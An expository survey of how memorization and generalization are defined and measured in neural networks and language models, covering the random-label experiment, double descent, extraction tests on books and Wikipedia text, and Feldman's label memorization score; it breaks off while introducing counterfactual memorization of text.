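# Generalization and memorization in large models: is there a principled boundary?

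## How models learn, and what memorizing and generalizing mean

A machine learning model is a program that learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match a large collection of examples. It generalizes when it gives right answers on cases outside those examples, and it memorizes when it stores particular examples, sometimes word for word. Large models do both. A language model can turn "jump" into "jumped" by a rule that covers thousands of English verbs, but it probably has to memorize that "go" becomes "went" and that Paris is the capital of France. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, use these examples to argue that a useful model needs both abilities.

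Researchers do not agree on where memorization ends and generalization begins. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Memorization in deep learning* and found no widely adopted definition of memorization. Many papers used the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, called the distinction somewhat artificial, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say where general patterns stop and stored samples start.

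### Training data, test data and the gap between them

The simplest setting is classification, where a function called a classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains classification with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Researchers split such a collection into training data, whose images and labels they use to fit the classifier, and test data, which they hold back to check the classifier on images it wasn't trained on.

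Learning theory assumes that the training and test sets come from the same fixed but unknown probability distribution over labelled images. A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it mislabels, and its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example from that distribution. Nobody can compute the true risk without knowing the distribution, but the error on test data estimates it. Generalization, in this setting, is accuracy on unseen examples from the same distribution. The generalization gap is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on unseen data, so a classifier that correctly labels 99% of its training images and 90% of new ones has a gap of nine percentage points.

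A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes scores about 10% on both the training and test sets. Some researchers also use "generalization" for something more demanding, which is success on kinds of task that were missing from the training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses the word this way. It reports that the rate of illegal moves rose sharply as positions became less familiar, though the rules of chess are the same in every position. A model can fail like this outside the training distribution while its accuracy on new cases from the original source stays high.

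A language model fits the same scheme, with the next piece of text in the place of the label. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any run of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole passage:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes by picking a next token according to its probabilities, appending it and repeating. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the training text, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. It does this by lowering the loss, the negative logarithm of that product. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that this objective, taken literally, rewards memorizing, because a model that has stored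 which token follows each prefix in the training text would get the lowest possible loss.

A model trained on enough text does not memorize all of it. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web pages, going through them roughly 12 times, and its loss on the training text was only about 10% lower than its loss on unseen text. Despite this small gap, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to print hundreds of passages from its training data verbatim. The gap is an average over all examples, so it can be small even when the model has memorized a few of them in full.

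### Memorizing as the opposite of generalizing

The older view treated memorizing and generalizing as opposites. It starts from capacity, meaning how flexibly a class of models can fit any set of labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of a shopper predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier marks off part of the square as "good". If the classifier can use only straight lines, even the best line may miss the real pattern, and the classifier underfits. If it can use any curve, it can loop around each good mango in the sample, including those that were good by luck, and misjudge the next mango. This is overfitting, where the classifier matches accidents of its training data and loses accuracy on new cases. On this view, error on new cases first falls and then rises as capacity grows, tracing a U.

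A theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971 partly supports this picture. If a class of classifiers has finite capacity, then with enough examples the training error is probably close to the true risk for every classifier in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. If the capacity is infinite, no such guarantee exists. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gap between training error and true risk only for models too limited to memorize arbitrary labels. Farné and colleagues report the slogan that grew out of this, "generalization begins where memorization ends".

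The theorem does not establish the converse, so a class flexible enough to memorize anything might still do well on the data that people care about. The stronger belief, that a model with no mistakes on its training examples has overfitted them and will usually do badly on new cases, was a rule of thumb. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites it from a standard textbook. Nearest-neighbour classifiers were always an awkward case for this rule, because they store the whole training set and label a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, so any generalizing they do relies on storage.

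### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues upset the older view with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several image-classifying neural networks on CIFAR-10 twice each, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The figures below are for networks trained without regularizers, which are the usual methods for limiting a model's capacity, such as penalizing large parameters or randomly cropping the images. Inception and AlexNet are networks designed for images, and the third is a plain network with three layers of 512 units.

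| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% | 89.96 |
| Plain, 3 × 512 | true | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Plain, 3 × 512 | random | 100% | 10.48% | 89.52 |

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can get the training labels right only by storing them. Its test accuracy stays at the 10% expected from guessing. The networks fitted these labels with no change to their settings and only modestly longer training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

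The network, its size and the training procedure were identical in the two runs, but the gap was 14 points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. This is a problem for the classical account, because any explanation of the small gap based only on the network and its training applies equally to the random labels. Regularization does not solve the problem either, since Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping or the parameter penalty, and 89.05% with both.

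The experiment proves that these networks can store every label, but not that they do so when the labels are real. Still, some of the perfect score on true labels must come from stored labels. A network that is right on about 86% of unseen images would presumably have missed about one in seven of its training images if it had not trained on them. The label memorization score makes this idea exact by comparing training with and without a given example.

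Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. So a single network can learn whatever regularity remains and memorize the rest. Farné and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mixture, in which a hidden rule supplies most of the training labels and coin flips supply the others, which stand for isolated facts. The training data look exactly like data from a rule with some noise in the labels, but the trained model has to both apply the rule to new inputs and recall the coin-flip labels it saw. With enough spare parameters a model can do both, though the regularization that is best for the rule can damage recall of the facts. Whether storing a random label is a defect or a success therefore depends on what one wants from the model, and can't be determined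 from the training data.

### Interpolation

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. Belkin and colleagues measured how test error changes as models grow past the size at which this becomes possible. In one experiment, they trained simple networks of varying size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error followed the classical U until the number of parameters equalled the number of images. At that point, called the interpolation threshold, the model's predictions were useless. Beyond it the error fell again, and the largest models beat the best small one. This pattern is called double descent. Belkin and colleagues propose that a model at the threshold has to bend sharply to pass through every point, whereas a much larger model can fit the points exactly in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth fit.

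The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem ties generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the single model that training finds, and no theorem links that to generalization. They also explain why the classical bounds cannot simply be extended to interpolating models, which have zero training error. Suppose one label in ten is pure noise, so even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of new cases. The gap between an interpolating model's training error and its error on new cases is then at least 10 percentage points, however much data it trains on, so any bound on the gap that shrinks towards zero with more data must be false for that model. Researchers have derived the double-descent curve rigorously for some tractable cases, including linear regression, but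 according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory is still missing.

Not every large model interpolates its training data. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need around a billion parameters to do so on ImageNet, more than many networks for that task had. GPT-2 did not come close to fitting its training text exactly, yet it memorized passages from it. The random-label result concerns networks that fit their training data exactly, which language models may never do, so memorization in language models needs separate evidence.

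### Entropy and mutual information

Some definitions of memorization count stored information, in bits, where others count right answers. They rely on two quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain the bit as a halving: a fact that rules out half of the probability gives one bit of information. An outcome of probability p then carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy of a random quantity X is the average over its outcomes:

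H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

If an urn holds marbles in four equally likely colours, each colour has probability ¼ and drawing it gives 2 bits of information, so the entropy is 2 bits. If every marble is blue, the entropy is zero because the draw gives no new information.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose the urn holds objects of different shapes, again in four equally likely colours, and someone sees only a black-and-white photograph of the object drawn. If each shape comes in only one colour, the photograph reveals the colour, and the mutual information between shape and colour is 2 bits. If the round objects are blue or green in equal numbers and the square ones yellow or grey, the photograph narrows four possible colours to two, and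 the mutual information is 1 bit. If every shape comes equally in all four colours, the mutual information is zero.

If the training data takes the place of the colour and the trained model takes the place of the photograph, mutual information measures how much the model reveals about its training data. By itself this is too blunt a measure of memorization, because a model that had learned only English grammar would also reveal something about its data, at least to someone who did not know English. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) therefore separates the information a model holds about its particular dataset from the information it holds about the process that generated the data, and calls only the latter "generalization".

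### Three separate questions

The boundary between memorizing and generalizing raises three questions that need different kinds of answers. The first is whether a definition can tell the two apart, which we can judge by how it classifies hard cases. The second is whether a model can be accurate, especially on rare cases, without memorizing. Theorems and experiments can address this, though the theorems' premises may not hold for real data. The third is how much copying from the training data is acceptable, which depends on whose data they are and what harm the copying does. A mathematical bound can set a precise limit. Differential privacy, for example, guarantees that adding or removing one unit of training data barely changes the probability of any outcome of training. But somebody still has to choose the unit and the strength of the guarantee.

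If a phone number appears once in the training text and a model prints it when given the owner's name, the model has clearly memorized it. No pattern in the language yields the digits, so a model trained without that page would have to guess. Seven random digits carry about 23 bits, so a guess would be right about once in ten million tries.

Whether accuracy requires storing the number depends on the task. The model can write good English and answer questions about everybody else without it, but if the task is to give this person's number, there is no other way to be right. (Between these extremes lie rare examples that help with other cases like them, and they are the subject of the long-tail theorem, which gives conditions under which the most accurate learner has to memorize.)

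Neither answer decides whether the copying is acceptable. Printing a pharmacy's phone number is useful, but printing a private person's may be unacceptable, even though it carries just as many bits. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 would output a private individual's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address. The person had posted these details online as the contact for a software project, so they were not secret, but the model repeated them outside that setting.

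## Memorization judged by what a model reproduces

The most direct sign that a language model has memorized a passage from its training data is that it reproduces the passage word for word. Anyone can check this by comparing the output with the original. Several definitions of memorization start from this idea but differ in who chooses the prompt, how long and exact the copy must be, and how often the model must produce it.

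### Prompts and exact continuations

Early testers worked without the training data. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate large amounts of text and then searched the web for matches, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues extended such attacks to commercial models. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) restate the definition behind this work, which counts a training text as extractable if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. They object that this definition allows the prompt to contain the text itself.

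Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this extreme case on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data are public. They asked it to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 that were too recent to be included. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the new ones, so its repeating the training passages is no evidence of memorization.

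A stricter test fixes the prompt. In discoverable extraction, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) define it in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, the tester takes a training example z, cuts it into a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of k tokens, and gives the model only the prefix. The example is extractable if the model's next k tokens match the suffix exactly. Testers usually set both a and k to 50, which is about 35 to 40 English words each. They also usually have the model write by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The example then passes only if

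zᵢ = the most probable token after z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, for every i from a + 1 to a + k

*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) calls this same test "extractable memorization", so a reader who sees the word "extractable" has to check whether the tester had the training data, which makes a large difference to the results. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats attacks without the training data as a loose lower bound on what a model has memorized. It treats the prefix test as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, since an attacker rarely has the true first half of a passage. In 2022, Carlini and a different group ran the prefix test with prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), they found that memorization was more common than researchers had believed and would likely get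 worse as models grow.

### Copies that appear only some of the time

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but most users get randomly sampled text that differs each time. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the open model Pythia 12B was given the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, then diverged because the model ranked the correct 37th token second. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% probability of producing the entire rest of the passage.

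They therefore replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Let p_z be the probability that the model follows the prefix with the exact suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. A single run of the model over the text gives all of them, so nobody has to sample thousands of outputs. A user who tries n times gets the suffix at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Reaching a chosen probability p therefore takes

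n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

attempts, and the text is then "(n, p)-discoverably extractable". For the passage above, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of a copy.

The greedy test can miss much of the text that repeated sampling would extract. Hayes and colleagues tried it on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in Pythia's training data. Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of them greedily, but 9.04% could be extracted by repeated sampling. Pythia 1B also appeared more prone to extraction than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, under the greedy test, but less prone under the probabilistic measure. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no standard values for n and p. A developer might accept a high risk for a generic phrase but not for a phone number, which an attacker can check by other means after each attempt.

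A model can also make a near-copy with a comma or a word out of place. Approximate extraction accepts any output within a fixed edit distance of the suffix. Edit distance is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied exact and approximate extraction to Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B, allowing up to 100,000 attempts per passage. Exact copies covered 12.3% of the book, and copies within five token edits per 50-token passage covered at least 18.7%. The limit of five edits is a convention, and a close paraphrase would still exceed it.

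### Text that a model has never seen

A fluent model will sometimes complete a text correctly without having trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed texts from the training data, trained a new model and checked which of the texts it could still complete. Even with a strict filter, it could complete some of them, including the alphabet printed with dashes, a run of headings from "Part 1" to "Part 9", the dates of successive days in December, and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. The alphabet and the dates follow a pattern that a model can learn from other examples. The order of the presidents follows no such pattern, so the model must have learned it from other text that the filter left in place.

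Removing every version of a text from training data is hard. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated a version of the experiment with a smaller OLMo model, deleting every exact occurrence of 1,000 texts that the model could complete. Many of the texts it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate that exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting the exact wording left the variants in the data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues raise this objection against Liu and colleagues. They agree that a match alone proves little, but they reject the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They consider it reliable once testers measure how often a model completes comparable text that it cannot have seen.

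In an artificial language, one can calculate how well a model could do without memorizing any particular sentence. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on a grammar that allows exactly 2,000,000 sentences, all equally likely. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but no particular sentence, gives each one a probability of 1 in 2,000,000. If it gives the training sentences a higher probability than that, it must have stored something about them. As training went on, the largest model exceeded this probability on the training sentences by more and more, and it got worse on new sentences.

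Nobody can calculate this limit for English, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimate it from controls. They collect N texts that resemble the suspect text in source, format and length but are too recent for the model to have seen, and score each by the probability the model assigns it. They then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and set the threshold at the Kth highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 99 controls and α = 5%, that is the fifth highest score. A suspect text counts as memorized only if it scores above the threshold. An unseen text drawn in the same way as the controls would be equally likely to land at any rank among them, so it would pass with a probability of at most 5%.

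In one test, OLMo 2 32B had to complete 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 later ones. With a suffix of 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, and the false-alarm rate on the later passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary predictability. With a suffix of 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-alarm rate was 0.04%. That rate came from a single later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The 50-token convention therefore works well, at least for encyclopedia prose.

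For a single book there is no population to sample from, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compare it with a newer book by the same author. By this comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% turned up within 100,000 attempts. The probability threshold for counting a passage as memorized is very low because the model gives unseen prose such tiny probabilities. Across the four pairs of books, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear, so in practice no user will see it. They therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes this comparison and also appears within a realistic number of attempts.

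### Short prompts and long outputs

Schwarzschild and colleagues measure the prompt instead of the probability. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a text has to be at least as long as the text. If a shorter prompt produces it, they argue, the model must have supplied the rest. Their adversarial compression ratio for a text y is

ACR(y) = (tokens in y) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output y)

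"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" (Schwarzschild et al., 2024) divides the length of a training text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it, and counts the text as memorized if this ratio is above 1. Trying every prompt is infeasible, so the paper uses an automated search, which may miss the shortest prompt and so understate the ratio. On Pythia models, the search found a prompt shorter than the text for almost half of a set of famous quotations and for some Wikipedia sentences. It never found one for random strings of tokens or for sentences from news articles published after training.

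The ratio detects some memorization that the prefix test misses. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model could not complete any of that 5% exactly, but short prompts still elicited a considerable share of it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that the criterion can also count a text as memorized when the model never saw it in training. With Llama 2 13B, a 14-token prompt elicited a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a ratio of 1.21. But a 22-token prompt also elicited a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, a ratio of 1.05. They had relaxed the criterion somewhat, requiring a high average probability per token instead of an exact greedy match, and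 the Brunson prompt reused words from the remark. Still, the result isn't surprising. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token of a searched prompt can carry up to 15 bits, while a good model needs only a few bits per token to encode ordinary English. A short, odd-looking prompt could therefore encode a longer sentence that the model has never seen. This casts doubt on the threshold of 1, but it is still hard to explain how a few tokens could elicit a long text that the model hasn't stored.

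### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, ask why a continuation is probable. A model might follow "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it remembers a particular page, or because John Doe is a common placeholder name. For a prefix p and a suffix s, Bayes' rule gives

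P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The prefix test measures the left-hand side. This can be large because P(s) is large, meaning that the suffix is common whatever comes before it. It can also be large because P(p | s) / P(p) is large, meaning that the suffix goes with this prefix in particular. Tiwari and colleagues argue that a common suffix is not a memorized one. By Bayes' rule, P(p | s) / P(p) equals P(s | p) / P(s), which they can estimate from the model alone. They call a training sequence prior-aware memorized if it meets two conditions:

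P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The threshold m ensures that the model is reasonably likely to print the suffix, and n ensures that the prefix makes the suffix much more likely than it would otherwise be. To estimate P(s), they average the suffix's probability after 5,000 random passages from the training data. They set m at 0.01 for 4-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. For each model, they set n to the average ratio over sequences known to be easy to predict.

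To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorization, which measures how much training on an example improves a model's performance on it. They took 50 prefix–suffix pairs, each ending in a name, from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and for each pair trained a separate small model without it. The correlation was 0.71, so one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is modest support, since the test used only 50 pairs and small models. They recommend the ratio only for ranking examples.

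They then applied both conditions to training sequences from two families of open models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that counted as memorized under the prefix test failed the prior-aware test and looked statistically common. The share was highest for names of four tokens. About 40% failed even in a set of 50-token suffixes that each occur only once in the training data.

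These percentages depend on n, which has no fixed rate of false alarms. It is also doubtful that a model hasn't stored a suffix just because the suffix is common. One low-scoring example is "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski". Jaworski was a Watergate prosecutor, and a model can't derive his name from the rules of English, so it can only know the name from text that mentions him. A low score suggests that the model doesn't depend on one particular sentence, but it may still have stored the fact from several.

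### Five hard cases

The differences between the definitions are clearest on texts where most people have a firm view of what the model is doing. The table assumes that each text is in the training data and that the model completes it correctly. The verdicts follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Text | Exact continuation | Compression ratio above 1 | Prior-aware | Comparison with unseen controls |
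|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | memorized | memorized | memorized | not memorized, if the controls are also number sequences |
| The first 1,000 digits of pi | memorized | memorized | memorized | memorized |
| A national anthem | memorized | memorized | memorized | memorized |
| "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by" | memorized, if short suffixes count | probably not memorized | not memorized | probably not memorized |
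| A phone number that appears once | memorized, if short suffixes count | unclear | memorized | memorized |

A model that can count doesn't need to store the numbers from 1 to 1,000, but three of the four definitions label the sequence as memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" gives a very high ratio, and they place such cases in a grey area outside their main concern, creative works. The prior-aware test also fails here. The numbers from 51 to 100 are very unlikely after a random web page and almost certain after the numbers from 1 to 50, so the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous. It is also enormous for the second half of an anthem, so probably no value of n separates the two cases. The Bayes argument separates suffixes that are common everywhere from suffixes that depend on the prefix, but a suffix can depend on its prefix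 through a rule such as counting.

Pi is the reverse case. A short program can compute its digits, so the sequence contains very little information, but a language model that recites them has presumably stored them rather than calculated them. A suitable control would be a constant whose digits nobody has published, since a model that calculated would do equally well on both.

The prior-aware test works best on the two short texts, "John Doe" and the phone number. The prefix test can't distinguish them, because both count as memorized if short suffixes are allowed and neither does if the suffix must be 50 tokens long. The compression ratio is unreliable for the phone number, which is only a few tokens long, because a prompt that identifies its owner may be just as long. The prior-aware test distinguishes the two texts because P(s) is higher for the name, which appears after many kinds of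 text, than for the number, which appears after hardly any.

Comparison with unseen controls gives the most sensible answers, but only if the tester picks the right controls. The counting sequence would look memorized if the controls were ordinary prose. The comparison can't determine which regularities a model may exploit without being said to have memorized, so the tester has to decide that in advance.

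### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the probabilistic test to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used as training data. They drew half at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

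For each book, they took a 100-token passage starting every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if the model, given the first 50 tokens, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 50 exactly. This standard is demanding because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the last 50 tokens of at least one extracted passage.

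Most models had memorized little of most books. Coverage was below 2% for most titles with both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares the Harry Potter novel with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* at stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
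|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. All three models are similar in size and had trained on Books3, so neither size nor presence in the training data alone determined whether a model memorized a book. Many books had intermediate coverage, and their figures depended on the test. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

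These figures describe passages of 50 tokens, and a model that can supply every passage may still be unable to write out the whole book. Llama 3.1 70B could do so with *Harry Potter*. Given a few words of the first line and then only the heading of each new chapter, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. In *Memorization*, a separate study of Llama 3 70B, Ma, Domingo and colleagues rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost completely from its first 500 tokens, but could not do the same with every book.

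Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B. If all the books were equally long, a model would score 0.6% whether it had memorized 1,200 of the 200,000 books completely and nothing of the others, or 0.6% of each book. A developer can use the average to estimate how much of a collection could leak and to compare models roughly. An author can learn almost nothing from it about their own book, and courts generally judge copyright infringement work by work. The average also falls whenever a developer adds text that the model doesn't memorize, even though the model can still reproduce everything it could before.

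### Where a copy comes from

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked their method on text that the models could not have memorized. One check used a novel from 2025. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is at least twelve orders of magnitude below their threshold. Another check used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could complete only a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and which also appear on many websites.

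An output test with a long suffix and clean controls can therefore establish that a model contains a text and can reproduce it. But the output doesn't show which source the model learned the text from. The researchers inferred from what they knew about the training data that Phi 4's copy of the Obama passage probably did not come from Coates's book. Ma and colleagues found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, which suggests that extraction is largely due to repeated copies across the web, but popular books may differ from obscure ones in other ways. To determine whether a model can reproduce a passage because of one particular text, one has to know what it would have written without training on that text.

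## Memorization judged by training with and without an example

A model's output can match a training text for reasons that have little to do with that text. The model may reproduce a sequence of numbers because it can count, or a speech because it read the same speech on another website. A more direct test of memorization is to train the model again without the text and see what changes. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) used this comparison to define memorization for classifiers, and other researchers have since adapted the definition to text and images.

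### The label memorization score

Let S be a training set of n labelled examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and let A be a training method. Training involves chance, because a network usually starts from random parameters, so running A on S several times gives several different models. Feldman's score for example i compares two probabilities:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where h trained on S, − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where h trained on S without example i

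Suppose 95% of models trained on a photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, and 90% of models trained without it also do. The score is the difference, 0.05, which is small because models can usually learn to label the photograph from the other bobsleds in the data. If the sled is upside down and half out of the frame, the figures might be 95% and 20%, which gives a score of 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed level, such as 0.5.

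The chance of getting an example right after training on it is therefore the chance of getting it right without it, plus the score. If nothing else in the data helps to predict a label, a model can fit that label only by memorizing it. For instance, when a label is chosen at random from ten classes, a model trained without the example gets it right 10% of the time. If a model trained with the example always gets it right, the example's score is 0.9.

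### Why the average score equals the generalization gap

We assume that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution. The first probability in the score is the chance that a model correctly predicts an example it was trained on. Its average over all n examples is the expected training accuracy.

The second probability concerns a model that trained on the other n − 1 examples and then has to label example i. Example i played no part in that training and comes from the same distribution, so for this model it is simply a new case. Averaged over possible training sets, the second probability is therefore the expected accuracy on new cases of a model with n − 1 training examples. It is the same for every i. Subtracting gives

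average expected score = expected training accuracy with n examples − expected accuracy on new cases with n − 1 examples

The right-hand side is the generalization gap, except that the model in the second term has one example fewer. Feldman notes that this makes a negligible difference in practice, typically less than 1/n. (The printed lemma has its two error terms in the reverse order, which appears to be a slip.)

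In the random-label experiment, the Inception network had a gap of about 90 points, so by the identity the average score must have been about 0.9. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 80% of the labels must have scored 0.5 or more. With the true labels, the gap was about 14 points and the average score about 0.14. That average could come from 14% of the labels scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from every label scoring 0.14. The gap therefore gives the total amount of label memorization but not its distribution.

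Usynin and colleagues argue that memorization can't be reduced to overfitting. This seems to contradict the identity, but the disagreement is mostly about what "overfitting" means. If it means a large generalization gap, it is the same as high average label memorization. If it means worse accuracy on new cases, it is different, because a model can memorize more labels while its accuracy on new cases improves.

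### Estimating the score

Computing the scores directly would require training a separate set of models for each example. Because each run is random, estimating the score of example i with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² models trained without it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates that n examples would take about n/σ² runs, which is five million for 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1.

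They avoided this by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. The difference in accuracy on an example between the models that trained on it and those that did not estimates its score. Each run contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of runs needed no longer depends on n. With the 4,000 runs they used for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their error bound gives a standard deviation of at most 0.035. However, the estimate describes models trained on 70% of the data, which may need to memorize more than models trained on all of it.

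Influence functions avoid retraining by using derivatives of the loss to approximate the effect of training without an example. Usynin and colleagues report that these approximations agree poorly with actual retraining in deep networks, and they prefer retraining when there is enough computing power.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that was 720 times faster, training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They concluded that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. Those layers had trained on every image, so even the models "without" an image had already learned from it. For the same reason, measuring memorization in a fine-tuned model by varying only the fine-tuning data could miss what the model memorized in pretraining.

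### Counterfactual memorization of text

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaces correct labelling with accuracy per token, because text has no labels. The model predicts each token from the true text before it, and a prediction is correct if the model's top choice matches the actual token. A document's counterfactual memorization is the average accuracy on that document of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it.

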